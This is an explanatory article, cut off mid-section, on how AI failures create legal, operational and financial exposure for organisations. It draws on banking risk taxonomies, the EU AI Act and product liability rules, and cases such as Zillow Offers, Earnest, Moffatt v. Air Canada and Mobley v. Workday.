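# Legal, operational and financial dimensions of AI risk, and how new AI regulation applies to each

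## What legal, operational and financial risk mean for AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can give wrong answers, treat some people unfairly, leak data or stop working. Risk managers commonly sort the consequences for organisations that build or use these systems into legal, operational and financial risk. Roughly, legal risk covers fines, damages and court orders, operational risk covers disruption to the organisation's work, and financial risk covers losing money. The three overlap considerably. A lender whose scoring software wrongly rejects applicants may have to switch the software off and answer a discrimination claim, both of which would reduce its profit.

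Much of the vocabulary comes from banking, where supervisors require banks to hold capital against operational losses and so need to define those losses. Most of it applies fairly easily to other organisations.

### Risk, scenario, exposure and control

Risk managers define risk as the likelihood of an event combined with the size of its consequences. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses this definition and includes good consequences as well as bad ones. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses a narrower definition. *Article 3*, the European Commission's official online text of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which excludes benefits.

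Risks that differ in likelihood and severity can have the same average cost. A chatbot that misstates a delivery date a thousand times a year, at €10 of compensation each time, costs €10,000 a year. A loan-scoring system with a 1% yearly chance of causing a €1 million loss has the same average cost. A small firm may still fear the second far more, because it could lose €1 million in a single year.

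A risk scenario describes a chain of events, from a cause through an AI failure to its consequences, in enough detail for someone to estimate its likelihood and cost. "Our hiring tool might be biased" is too vague for this. In a usable scenario, a retailer trains its screening tool on past hires, most of them men, the tool ranks women lower, a rejected applicant complains, and the regulator imposes a fine. *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk*, from the FAIR Institute, which promotes a method for estimating losses in money, criticises NIST's guidance on cybersecurity risk for listing threats, assets, vulnerabilities and consequences without coherently defining a scenario. It argues that a scenario should centre on a loss event. An organisation needs to specify that event before it can estimate how often the loss will occur and how much it will cost.

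Exposure is the loss or obligation the organisation could face if the scenario happens. For the retailer, that means the fine, any damages, the cost of rerunning the recruitment, and perhaps an order to stop using the tool. A control is any measure that makes the scenario less likely or its consequences smaller, such as a bias test before launch or a person who reviews rejections. *Operational risk* (2026), guidelines from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, separates inherent risk from residual risk. Inherent risk is the risk before considering controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. A board can then compare the residual risk with its risk appetite, the amount of risk it has decided in advance to accept.

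### The three dimensions

"Operational" describes where a failure occurs. *Definitions and application* (2023), a chapter of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's capital rules, gives the standard definition of operational risk as the possibility of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". For example, an insurer's claims-sorting system might stop working after a supplier changes the underlying model, leaving staff to sort claims by hand for three days.

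The Committee adds that operational risk includes legal risk but "excludes strategic and reputational risk". The definition therefore leaves out a bank's losses from spending heavily on an AI product nobody wants, which are strategic, and from customers leaving after a newspaper story about its chatbot, which are reputational. A figure that strictly follows the Basel definition can understate the cost of an AI failure, possibly by a lot when the damage is mostly lost trust. The Committee's guidelines do ask banks to consider both kinds of risk in operational risk management where appropriate.

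Legal risk is the possibility that an organisation will face fines, damages, settlements or orders because its conduct breached a law, a contract or someone's rights. For example, if a software company's AI assistant copies one customer's confidential file into an answer for another, the first customer can claim damages under its contract, and a data protection authority may open its own case.

Under EU banking law, as published on EUR-Lex, legal risk covers losses from events that result in legal proceedings, including breaches of contract, the bank's internal codes and rules on ethics. It excludes refunds and goodwill payments where the bank broke no rule and met its obligations on time. For example, vouchers sent to customers who disliked a slow but accurate chatbot would cost the bank money but would not count as legal risk.

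The financial risk of an AI failure is best understood as who bears the loss, when, and from what funds. Bankers often use the term differently, for losses on loans and investments. If a hospital's diagnostic software misreads scans, the hospital pays for repeat scans at once, may wait years for a settlement with the patients, and may find that its insurer disputes the claim. Whether the hospital can absorb the loss from the same medical error depends on when it settles and whether the insurer pays.

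### One event, several labels

Legal, operational and financial risk describe different aspects of a loss, so a manager cannot use them as separate categories for sorting losses. A €200,000 settlement over a faulty scoring system is operational in its cause, legal in how the claimant obtains the money and financial in its effect on the accounts. A manager who records the settlement under all three and then adds the totals will count it three times.

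Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, describes AI risks as multidimensional because the same risk scenario may have legal, operational and financial dimensions. In one of the paper's examples, criminals tamper with the data behind a selection system so that it favours men over women. The attack makes the system unfair, but it also involves unauthorised access to personal data, incorrect results and a failure of security controls, and Enríquez estimates the yearly loss from it in dollars. The examples are invented and not based on recorded losses, so they show that the dimensions can coincide but not how often they do.

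Bank regulators apply the same idea to operational losses. The European Commission adopted rules for classifying these losses in May 2026, and the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026) gives 23 September 2026 as the date they came into force. A bank must assign each loss event to the most relevant of seven types and to one category within that type. It must then attach every applicable label, and the available labels include legal risk, model risk, information technology risk and third-party risk. Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used, and the Commission notes that it can include errors in AI components. *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy*, published by ORX, an association that collects data on operational losses, explains that a label marks a characteristic or cause independently of the event type.

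For legal and model risk the bank does not decide freely. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) fixes which categories carry which label. Applied to a bank's credit-scoring system, it works out like this:

| What went wrong | Category | Legal-risk label | Model-risk label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rests on a wrong assumption | Model methodology | Always, as misconduct | Always |
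| The model is sound, but staff use it on the wrong kind of borrower | Model implementation and use | Possible, as other than misconduct | Always |
| The scoring system goes down | Infrastructure and system failure | Possible, as other than misconduct | Never |

The first row is a little strange because EU banking law ties legal risk to events that lead to legal proceedings, yet the annex labels every loss from a faulty model design as misconduct, whether or not anybody sues. This label is a bookkeeping convention and doesn't imply guilt. Still, it shows how far regulators have moved from treating these risks as separate, since a loss from a design error in a bank's AI model automatically gets a legal label. The rules govern how losses are recorded and bind only banks, but other organisations can choose to use the same method.

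### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

The losses described so far fall on the organisation. People affected by an AI system also suffer losses, which may be much larger. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) covers harm to individuals, groups, organisations, society and the environment. The Basel definition, by contrast, is used to calculate how much capital a bank needs, so a borrower's hardship counts only if it costs the bank money.

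Enríquez makes this split within legal risk, separating the risk of violating people's fundamental rights from the risk that companies fail to comply with the law. In Enríquez's example, a human resources department trains a selection system on biased data. For the applicant, the threat is the department, the vulnerability is belonging to a group that the data disfavours by gender, age or nationality, and the consequence is losing a deserved job. For the employer, the same facts could lead to a fine. Enríquez wants organisations to assess both risks in parallel because each depends on the other.

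The harm to people and the cost to the company can differ, though. An applicant who never learns that software ranked her last will not complain, and the employer may pay nothing for a serious injury to her. A company can also owe a fine for missing paperwork on a system that has hurt no one. Because harm to people's rights is hard to measure, Enríquez proposes studying how data protection authorities set their penalties, since they have to estimate the harm anyway. That seems a sensible way to predict a fine, but it is a weak measure of the harm itself, because an injury that no authority discovers would count as zero.

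An organisation therefore needs two entries for such a scenario, one for what it could lose and one for what the affected people could lose, because a low figure for its own losses does not show that theirs would also be low.

### Provider and deployer

An organisation's obligations under the EU AI Act depend partly on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its work; the Act does not cover people who use AI privately. If a software firm sells a CV-screening tool and a supermarket chain uses it to choose cashiers, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

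A company that pays a contractor to build a system and then sells it under its own brand is the provider, even though the contractor wrote the code. One organisation can also be both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. For example, a bank that develops a scoring model and runs it on its own loan applicants has the duties of both roles.

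Buying a system from a well-known supplier does not remove the deployer's exposure. Hodge (2024), in *AI and regulatory overlap*, reported for the International Bar Association that companies may not have realised that regulators can pursue them as users of the technology, and not necessarily its developer. The article relies on interviews with lawyers, who have an interest in companies worrying about this, but the Act's definitions support their point by including a separate category for organisations that only use AI.

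### Who owns which part

In a large organisation, different departments usually manage legal, operational and financial risk. Legal and compliance deal with claims and regulators, operations and technology keep the systems running, and finance handles reserves, budgets and often insurance. Each may keep its own risk register, a list of risks with their ratings, controls and owners.

A single faulty scoring system can appear in the legal register as a possible discrimination claim, in the technology register as a model error and in the finance register as a reserve for litigation. Perhaps all three include the same settlement, and perhaps none includes the weeks of manual work done while the system is off, because each department assumed that was someone else's cost. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision warns of gaps or overlaps when the people who manage different risks or buy insurance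 do not coordinate, and of unallocated responsibility when business units use inconsistent terms. According to Hodge, companies are so keen to avoid duplicating work on AI that they leave gaps in their checks, because each function assumes another is reviewing the system.

Sources differ on who should manage AI risk. Enríquez argues that finance, legal and compliance teams remain unaware of many technical aspects of AI, and that data scientists and AI engineers are the most suitable people to manage its risks. They know best how a model fails, but they may not know what a regulator will ask for afterwards or what an insurance policy covers. The Basel Committee's guidelines recommend risk committees that mix business, financial, legal and technical expertise. Adam Penman, a lawyer whom Hodge interviewed, would appoint one person with the authority to decide on AI risk and the accountability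 for managing it.

The people in charge need to see the whole event. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, describe the value of combining risk measures from individual systems and departments at the level of the whole enterprise. For AI, that works only if departments record the same event in a way that lets someone match their entries. The EU bank rules use one entry per event, with as many labels as apply. With that method, the legal and finance teams could each find the faulty scoring system under their own heading, and its cost would appear only once.

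## How one AI failure creates three kinds of exposure

An AI failure usually turns into a cost in several steps. The system gives a wrong output, a person or another program acts on it, and that action disrupts work or harms somebody. Then the problem is discovered, claims and investigations follow, and the organisation pays. The order can vary. A system that stops altogether disrupts work immediately, and everyone notices. But if it keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers, discovery can take months, and much of the disruption comes afterwards, when the organisation switches the system off.

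### An invented example: the lender

A hypothetical lender makes personal loans in several EU countries and in Colorado. It built and uses its own credit-scoring model, so it is both provider and deployer under the EU AI Act. The model scores each applicant, and the lender's software automatically refuses anyone who scores below a threshold.

The failure starts when a company that supplies the lender's income data changes its format and moves pension payments into a new field. The lender's model does not read that field, so a retired applicant with a comfortable pension appears to have almost no income. No error message appears, because a low income is a valid value.

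Scores for older applicants fall. These errors cause harm because the software acts on the scores without a check, wrongly refusing 2,000 people over five months. A loan officer who checked the refusals might have questioned why a retired teacher had an income of zero.

Suppose the lender receives 20,000 applications a month and normally approves 60% of them. The wrongful refusals, about 400 a month, lower the approval rate to 58%, a drop that a manager could easily attribute to seasonal variation. Applicants learn of their refusals immediately, but each sees only their own and cannot distinguish it from an ordinary rejection.

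A complaints handler is the first to notice a pattern. In the fifth month she sees that many recent complaints come from pensioners with good repayment records, and she asks the data team to look. The engineers find the unread field within a day, and the lender switches automatic scoring off. The failure now has consequences in all three dimensions:

| Dimension | What happens | Who sees the first sign |
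|---|---|---|
| Operational | Staff assess applications by hand while engineers repair the feed, retest the model and work out whom it wrongly refused | Data engineers, once somebody asks them to look |
| Legal | Refused applicants claim age discrimination, and authorities in the EU and Colorado ask for records and may order changes | The complaints handler, from the ages of the people complaining |
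| Financial | The lender loses interest on loans it should have made, pays for repairs and lawyers, and sets money aside for claims | The finance team, when lending falls below budget |

The legal exposure grew with every month that the mistake in the data feed went unnoticed. If the lender had compared refusal rates by age each month, it might have found the problem after about 400 wrongful refusals, and there would have been about a fifth as many possible claimants.

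### How the dimensions feed back into each other

A legal consequence can cause a new operational problem. Suppose a regulator orders the lender to keep automatic scoring off until an outside expert has tested the model. If staff can assess only 5,000 applications a month by hand, the other 15,000 applicants wait or go to a competitor. The lost business may eventually cost more than a fine.

A shortage of money can also prolong the failure. Suppose the lender has spent its technology budget for the year and postpones the repair by three months. If it turns the faulty system back on in the meantime, it will wrongly refuse roughly 1,200 more people, this time knowingly, and a regulator will probably treat that more severely. If it leaves the system off, it will earn less, leaving even less money for the repair.

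At this point, engineers may want to replace the faulty version quickly, while lawyers may want to keep it, with its logs, as evidence of what went wrong and when. Richard Kerr, who works in data forensics at the consultancy Kroll, told Hodge that the outcome of a case will depend on the quality of the evidence, including evidence of how the company trained its AI. An engineer who overwrites the old model may therefore end the disruption sooner but weaken the lender's defence.

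### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses directly from their owners in 2018, planning to renovate and resell them at a profit. The business, Zillow Offers, used an algorithm along with human pricing analysts to decide what to offer, and it collapsed in 2021.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington set out the shareholders' allegations about the collapse in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2024), without ruling on whether they were true. The shareholders alleged that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors by early 2021 and started a programme called Project Ketchup to buy houses faster. According to their account, managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also paid renovation contractors less, many of them took on less work, and the company accumulated houses that it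 could not yet sell.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 17 October, Bloomberg reported that Zillow would make no new offers for the rest of the year, which Zillow blamed on a backlog of renovations. By 1 November, it was marketing about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

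On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business because house prices were far harder to forecast than it had expected. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter. It also planned to cut about 25% of its workforce, or roughly 1,600 to 2,000 jobs based on press reports of 6,400 to 8,000 employees.

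It is hard to tell how much of this the algorithm caused. Zillow blamed its forecasts, but if the shareholders are right, managers were deliberately bidding above the algorithm's price, and a better forecast would not have prevented that. The 7,000 homes Zillow put up for sale had an average price of about $400,000. Seven percent of that is $28,000, which could easily wipe out the profit on a resale.

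Money also limited what Zillow was willing to do about the problem. The company said the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would take too much equity capital, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Zillow still had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, so it could probably have paid for another attempt at better forecasts, but it decided the attempt was not worth the risk.

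In February 2022, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling off its homes faster and on better terms than it had projected. The segment containing Zillow Offers still lost $881 million before tax in 2021, according to Zillow's results for the year. That figure includes ordinary running costs, and the segment had also lost money in 2020, so the write-down and expected losses that Zillow announced in November 2021 are a better guide to what the mispricing cost.

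The legal exposure came last. Investors sued on 16 November 2021, two weeks after the announcement, according to Hagens Berman (2026), the law firm that represents them. They accused Zillow of misleading them, partly by crediting the jump in purchases to better pricing models and strong demand without mentioning that managers had raised the offers. The bad prices alone would have given them little to sue over, because overpaying for a house is generally legal. Zillow replied that it had disclosed the pricing risks "from day one", according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

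The district court allowed the investors to sue as a group in August 2024, and the Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld that decision in September 2025. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal, as Wolfe (2026) reported in *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*. By then the case had lasted almost five years, and Zillow was facing a trial in September 2027.

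On 28 October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash to settle a class action, without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The settlement still needed a judge's approval. Zillow expected insurance to cover about $48 million, so it would pay about $164.5 million itself.

### The Earnest settlement

Earnest Operations, a US student loan company, has used AI-based models since 2014 to decide on loans, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced that Earnest would pay the state $2.5 million to resolve allegations about how it made those decisions (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

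The main allegation about the model concerned its use of the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a college fail to repay their loans. An applicant could therefore score worse because earlier students at her college hadn't repaid theirs. The attorney general alleged that, for one of Earnest's products, the variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to fare worse in approvals and loan terms. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage.

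The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest used a "Knockout Rule" that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and that it sent inaccurate refusal notices that kept people from understanding their creditworthiness. Inaccurate notices make a model's failure harder to detect, because an applicant who gets the wrong reason for a refusal is less likely to suspect the model.

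The parties resolved the matter without a court ruling. They signed an assurance of discontinuance, an agreement that takes the place of a court order, as DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) explains. Under the agreement, Earnest must stop using the default-rate variable and the immigration rule. It must also set up a detailed governance structure, keep written policies on the lawful use of AI, and report regularly to the attorney general on its compliance.

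The legal settlement changed how Earnest makes loans. Removing a variable changes the scores of everyone it affected, so Earnest presumably has to adjust and retest the model before using it again. That work and the years of reporting add to the $2.5 million cost, perhaps considerably.

### How the two cases compare

Zillow's exposure began in its operations, with overpriced purchases and a backlog of houses. Financial losses followed within months and legal trouble soon afterwards, and the legal bill came five years later. At Earnest, the publicly known sequence starts with the attorney general's allegations, and the payment and operational changes followed from the settlement. There is no public sign that the model had disrupted Earnest's work before then, and it may have been running exactly as its designers intended.

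This difference probably depends on who bore the initial loss. Zillow owned the houses, so it could see the problem when it compared what it had paid with what it could sell them for. At Earnest, the alleged harm fell on applicants. A lender that wrongly refuses a good borrower loses interest it might have earned, but its accounts don't record that loss. The invented lender has the same problem, so its first clue comes from complaints. Organisations whose AI systems make decisions about other people can't rely on their own accounts to reveal a failure, and need to check outcomes for those people directly.

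Zillow's settlement is 85 times Earnest's payment, but less than two-fifths of the write-down and further losses that Zillow announced in November 2021. The payment is the only one of Earnest's costs with a published figure.

None of these amounts measures the harm to people. The owners who sold to Zillow at inflated prices probably gained from the failure, while some of its employees lost their jobs. Earnest's payment goes to the state, and the attorney general's announcement contains no estimate of what refused applicants lost and no mention of compensation for them.

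### Why several regulators can act on the same event

A single event can breach laws enforced by different regulators. Hodge describes a UK bank with European customers whose AI credit scoring goes wrong. If the system gives lower scores to people from certain backgrounds, the bank may breach equality law. If it uses personal data without the necessary consent, the bank may breach data protection law, and if it steers customers towards unsuitable products, the bank may breach the rules of the UK's financial regulator. Advertising and competition authorities could also become involved, depending on what the bank claimed about its AI and how it set prices.

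Suppose the invented lender's software refused a retired teacher. An equality authority would ask whether the lender treated her worse because of her age. A data protection authority would ask whether it relied on inaccurate information about her income, and a financial supervisor would ask whether it had proper control of its model. Whoever enforces the EU AI Act would want to see the lender's tests and records. The facts are the same each time, but satisfying one authority would not settle the others' questions.

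Operating in several jurisdictions further increases the number of investigations. Colorado's attorney general has no power over refusals in Europe, and a European authority will not act on refusals in Colorado. Hodge notes that a company may face authorities in several EU member states. The lender could therefore face half a dozen investigations into one unread data field.

These investigations can run at the same time. According to Hodge, the EU AI Act provides that a penalty should, in principle, take account of other administrative fines for the same behaviour. This may reduce the total fines, but the lender still has to pay lawyers and produce documents for each case, and its applicants can still sue.

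A problem is also difficult to confine to one regulator. Nazli Cansin Karga, a competition lawyer whom Hodge interviewed, expects that when one regulator learns of bad conduct, others will probably find out and consider using their own powers. The UK's competition, data protection, communications and financial regulators have a forum for cooperating on digital matters. The lender should agree on one account of the dates, the cause and the number of people affected before it answers any authority, because authorities may compare its replies.

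An organisation can still face enforcement when one regulator has lost interest or when no law on AI applies yet. The law firm Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest settlement as the latest example of states taking action after the federal government scaled back enforcement. Massachusetts did not need a special AI law to act. Its attorney general relied on the state's existing consumer protection law and on federal fair lending laws, as Metrey (2025) points out in *No AI Law?*. Her office had warned companies in April 2024 that existing law applied to AI.

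## How an AI failure becomes a legal claim or a fine

Massachusetts acted against Earnest without a special AI law, and most people who want compensation for an AI failure also have to rely on general law. They need a legal ground for the claim, evidence for each part of it, and a defendant who can pay. To impose a fine, an authority has to establish a breach but often doesn't have to show that anyone suffered a loss. The EU AI Act adds its own fines to those under older laws.

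This is a simplified map of the main routes, and the details vary between countries:

| Route | Who may act | What they must prove | Who is liable | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence and misrepresentation | The person who suffered the loss | A duty of care, carelessness, and a loss that resulted from it | Whoever was careless, often the deployer | Compensation |
| Discrimination | The person treated worse, or a public authority | Intent, or a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage | The employer or lender, and possibly its software vendor | Lost pay, damages, orders to change the practice |
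| Data protection (EU) | The person whose data it is, or a data protection authority | A breach, plus actual harm if the person wants compensation | Mainly the organisation that decides how to use the data | Compensation, corrections, fines, orders |
| Product liability (EU) | An injured person | A defect, damage, and a link between them, but not carelessness | The manufacturer, or the importer of a non-EU product | Compensation for injury and for damage to private property or data |

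### A chatbot's wrong advice

Negligence law compensates people for losses caused by someone's failure to take reasonable care. When the careless act is a false statement, lawyers call it negligent misrepresentation. A Canadian dispute over a plane ticket shows how this applies to a chatbot.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought return flights from Vancouver to Toronto for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction six days after using the chatbot. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the refund.

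Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal said Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was available through the link. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have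 to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada's last defence relied on contract terms that it never gave the tribunal.

The tribunal calculated that Moffatt should have paid C$979.48 at the reduced fares, and awarded the C$650.88 that Moffatt had overpaid. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision carries little weight as a precedent. Steve Hedley, a legal academic, described it as low-level and its analysis as rather superficial in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), although he expected many similar cases. His criticism seems fair for the finding of carelessness. The tribunal decided that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, but it had no information from the airline about the type of chatbot or how it had been tested. A company with good test records might do better. The rejection of the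 separate-entity argument is much more likely to last, because a chatbot has no assets with which to pay a claim.

The sum is small, but software can give the same wrong answer to many customers. If 5,000 customers had each lost C$650.88 by relying on it, the airline would have owed about C$3.25 million, although many of them would not have bothered to claim.

Moffatt was also a customer, which made the duty of care easy to establish. This is harder for strangers who lose money because of someone else's AI system, since many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. According to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, summarised in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), courts and regulators generally treat AI as a tool and hold the deployer responsible for its outputs. A deployer is not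 generally liable without fault, but it can be liable for carelessness, misleading statements or missed regulatory duties.

### Two kinds of discrimination claim

Discrimination law covers unintended as well as deliberate unfairness. A claimant who alleges intentional discrimination must show that the defendant meant to treat a protected group worse, but a disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent. To bring a disparate impact claim in a US employment case, she must identify a specific practice and show that it causes a significant disadvantage for a protected group. The employer can still win if the practice is job-related and necessary for the business.

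Disparate impact claims fit AI failures better than claims of intentional discrimination, because a model can learn to rank a group lower without anyone intending it. But the claimant often recovers less money. Under Title VII, the main US law against discrimination at work, someone who proves only disparate impact can get back pay and a court order, but not compensatory or punitive damages, which require proof of intent.

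### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through Workday, a US company whose software helps employers manage and screen applications, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, although the jobs were with other companies. US employment discrimination laws apply mainly to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither.

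In *Mobley v. Workday* (July 2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the idea that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the laws at issue define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and the court held that a vendor could be an agent if employers had handed it one of their traditional functions. Rejecting applicants is one of those functions, and the court saw no difference between a person and a program performing it.

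This doesn't make every software company an agent. The court gave the example of an employer that sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly took part in that decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

The court also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling them that it does so. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. If they didn't know and the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge considered this a strong reason to allow claims against agents.

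The court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had argued only that Workday knew about its tools' effects, and knowledge alone does not establish intent. He may ask to restore those claims if evidence of intent emerges. The court allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed, based on the number and timing of rejections across many employers. At that stage it had to assume that his factual allegations were true, so it decided that a vendor can be liable as an agent but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

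In May 2025 the court let other applicants aged 40 or over join Mobley's age claim against Workday, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had only a "low bar" to meet. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin confirmed that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims over age, according to HR Dive (2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot, so the same claim could fail in another state.

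In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law. Hoff reported in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* (2026) that Workday's headquarters in the state gave those claims a sufficient basis. According to The American Bazaar, Workday had argued that California's law did not apply when it screened people outside California for jobs in other states and countries. If the ruling stands, a Californian vendor could face claims under its home state's law from applicants almost anywhere.

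On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. It also opposed new nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which it said would include millions of applicants. According to the court filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that customers choose whether to switch on the disputed features, that recruiters make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

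Workday's comparison is weaker than it sounds. Most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so the relevant figures are older applicants' rejection rates with and without the software, which Workday's comparison does not give. But the point about who was scored could be a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because someone the software never assessed has no claim over its assessment.

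A hearing is due on 9 March 2027. If Workday succeeds, the age claim will split into individual suits (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Most rejected applicants probably could not afford to sue on their own. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

Employers can still be held liable, whatever happens to Workday. The July 2024 order repeats an established rule that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else. According to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 also explicitly bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

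### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any AI system that processes personal data (information about an identifiable person), as privacy lawyer Lauren Wills-Dixon also told Hodge. Among other duties, organisations must have a legal basis for using the data and keep it accurate and secure. Most of the responsibility falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For bought AI software, the controller is usually the deployer.

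A person can complain to a data protection authority, which can order changes and, for the most serious breaches, impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the authority must show that the breach was intentional or negligent, but not that anyone suffered a loss. A person can also sue for compensation, including for distress, but must prove a breach, actual harm and a causal link between them.

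The retired teacher whom the invented lender refused may find this easier than proving age discrimination. She doesn't need statistics about other pensioners to show that the lender had the wrong income for her. She can also ask for a copy of her data. If the copy shows that income is missing, she can also use it as evidence for a discrimination claim.

The claimant starts with the burden of proof in negligence cases and in US discrimination cases such as Mobley's. Richard Kerr of Kroll told Hodge of a presumption that companies will have to prove their innocence, instead of claimants proving guilt. This is closer to the truth for data protection than for most other claims, because the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

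### The revised Product Liability Directive

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules with a version that expressly covers software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The old rules continue to apply to earlier products.

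Software counts as a product whether it is built into a machine or supplied on its own, and whether or not the user pays for it. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, has someone else develop it, sells it under its own name, or builds it for its own use. In most cases, a provider under the AI Act would therefore be a manufacturer under the directive.

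A deployer takes on a manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it or puts it into service. A clinic that retrains a diagnostic model for a new purpose should consider this before using the model on patients. If the original manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A contract can't exclude or limit liability to the injured person, so a liability cap between a vendor and its business customer doesn't affect that person's claim.

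A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how a product's ability to keep learning after release affects it. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left them. They cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or a lack of safety updates within their control. A company that can still update its AI model therefore remains responsible for keeping it safe.

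Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This could become an important defence for AI companies, because models sometimes fail in ways nobody predicted. But the test is objective, so the company's own surprise isn't enough. Member states may keep existing laws that remove this defence, or remove it for specific categories of product.

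An injured person normally has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who could be held liable. The right to sue usually ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury takes a long time to appear.

### How a compliance failure becomes evidence

Suppose a company sells a phone app that uses AI to recommend insulin doses. The app recommends far too much, and a user is hospitalised with dangerously low blood sugar. She still has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She has her hospital records and a screenshot, but she cannot inspect the model.

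The directive first helps her obtain evidence. If she presents enough to make her claim plausible, the court must require the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as test results and error logs. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the material in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a million lines of raw logs. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective.

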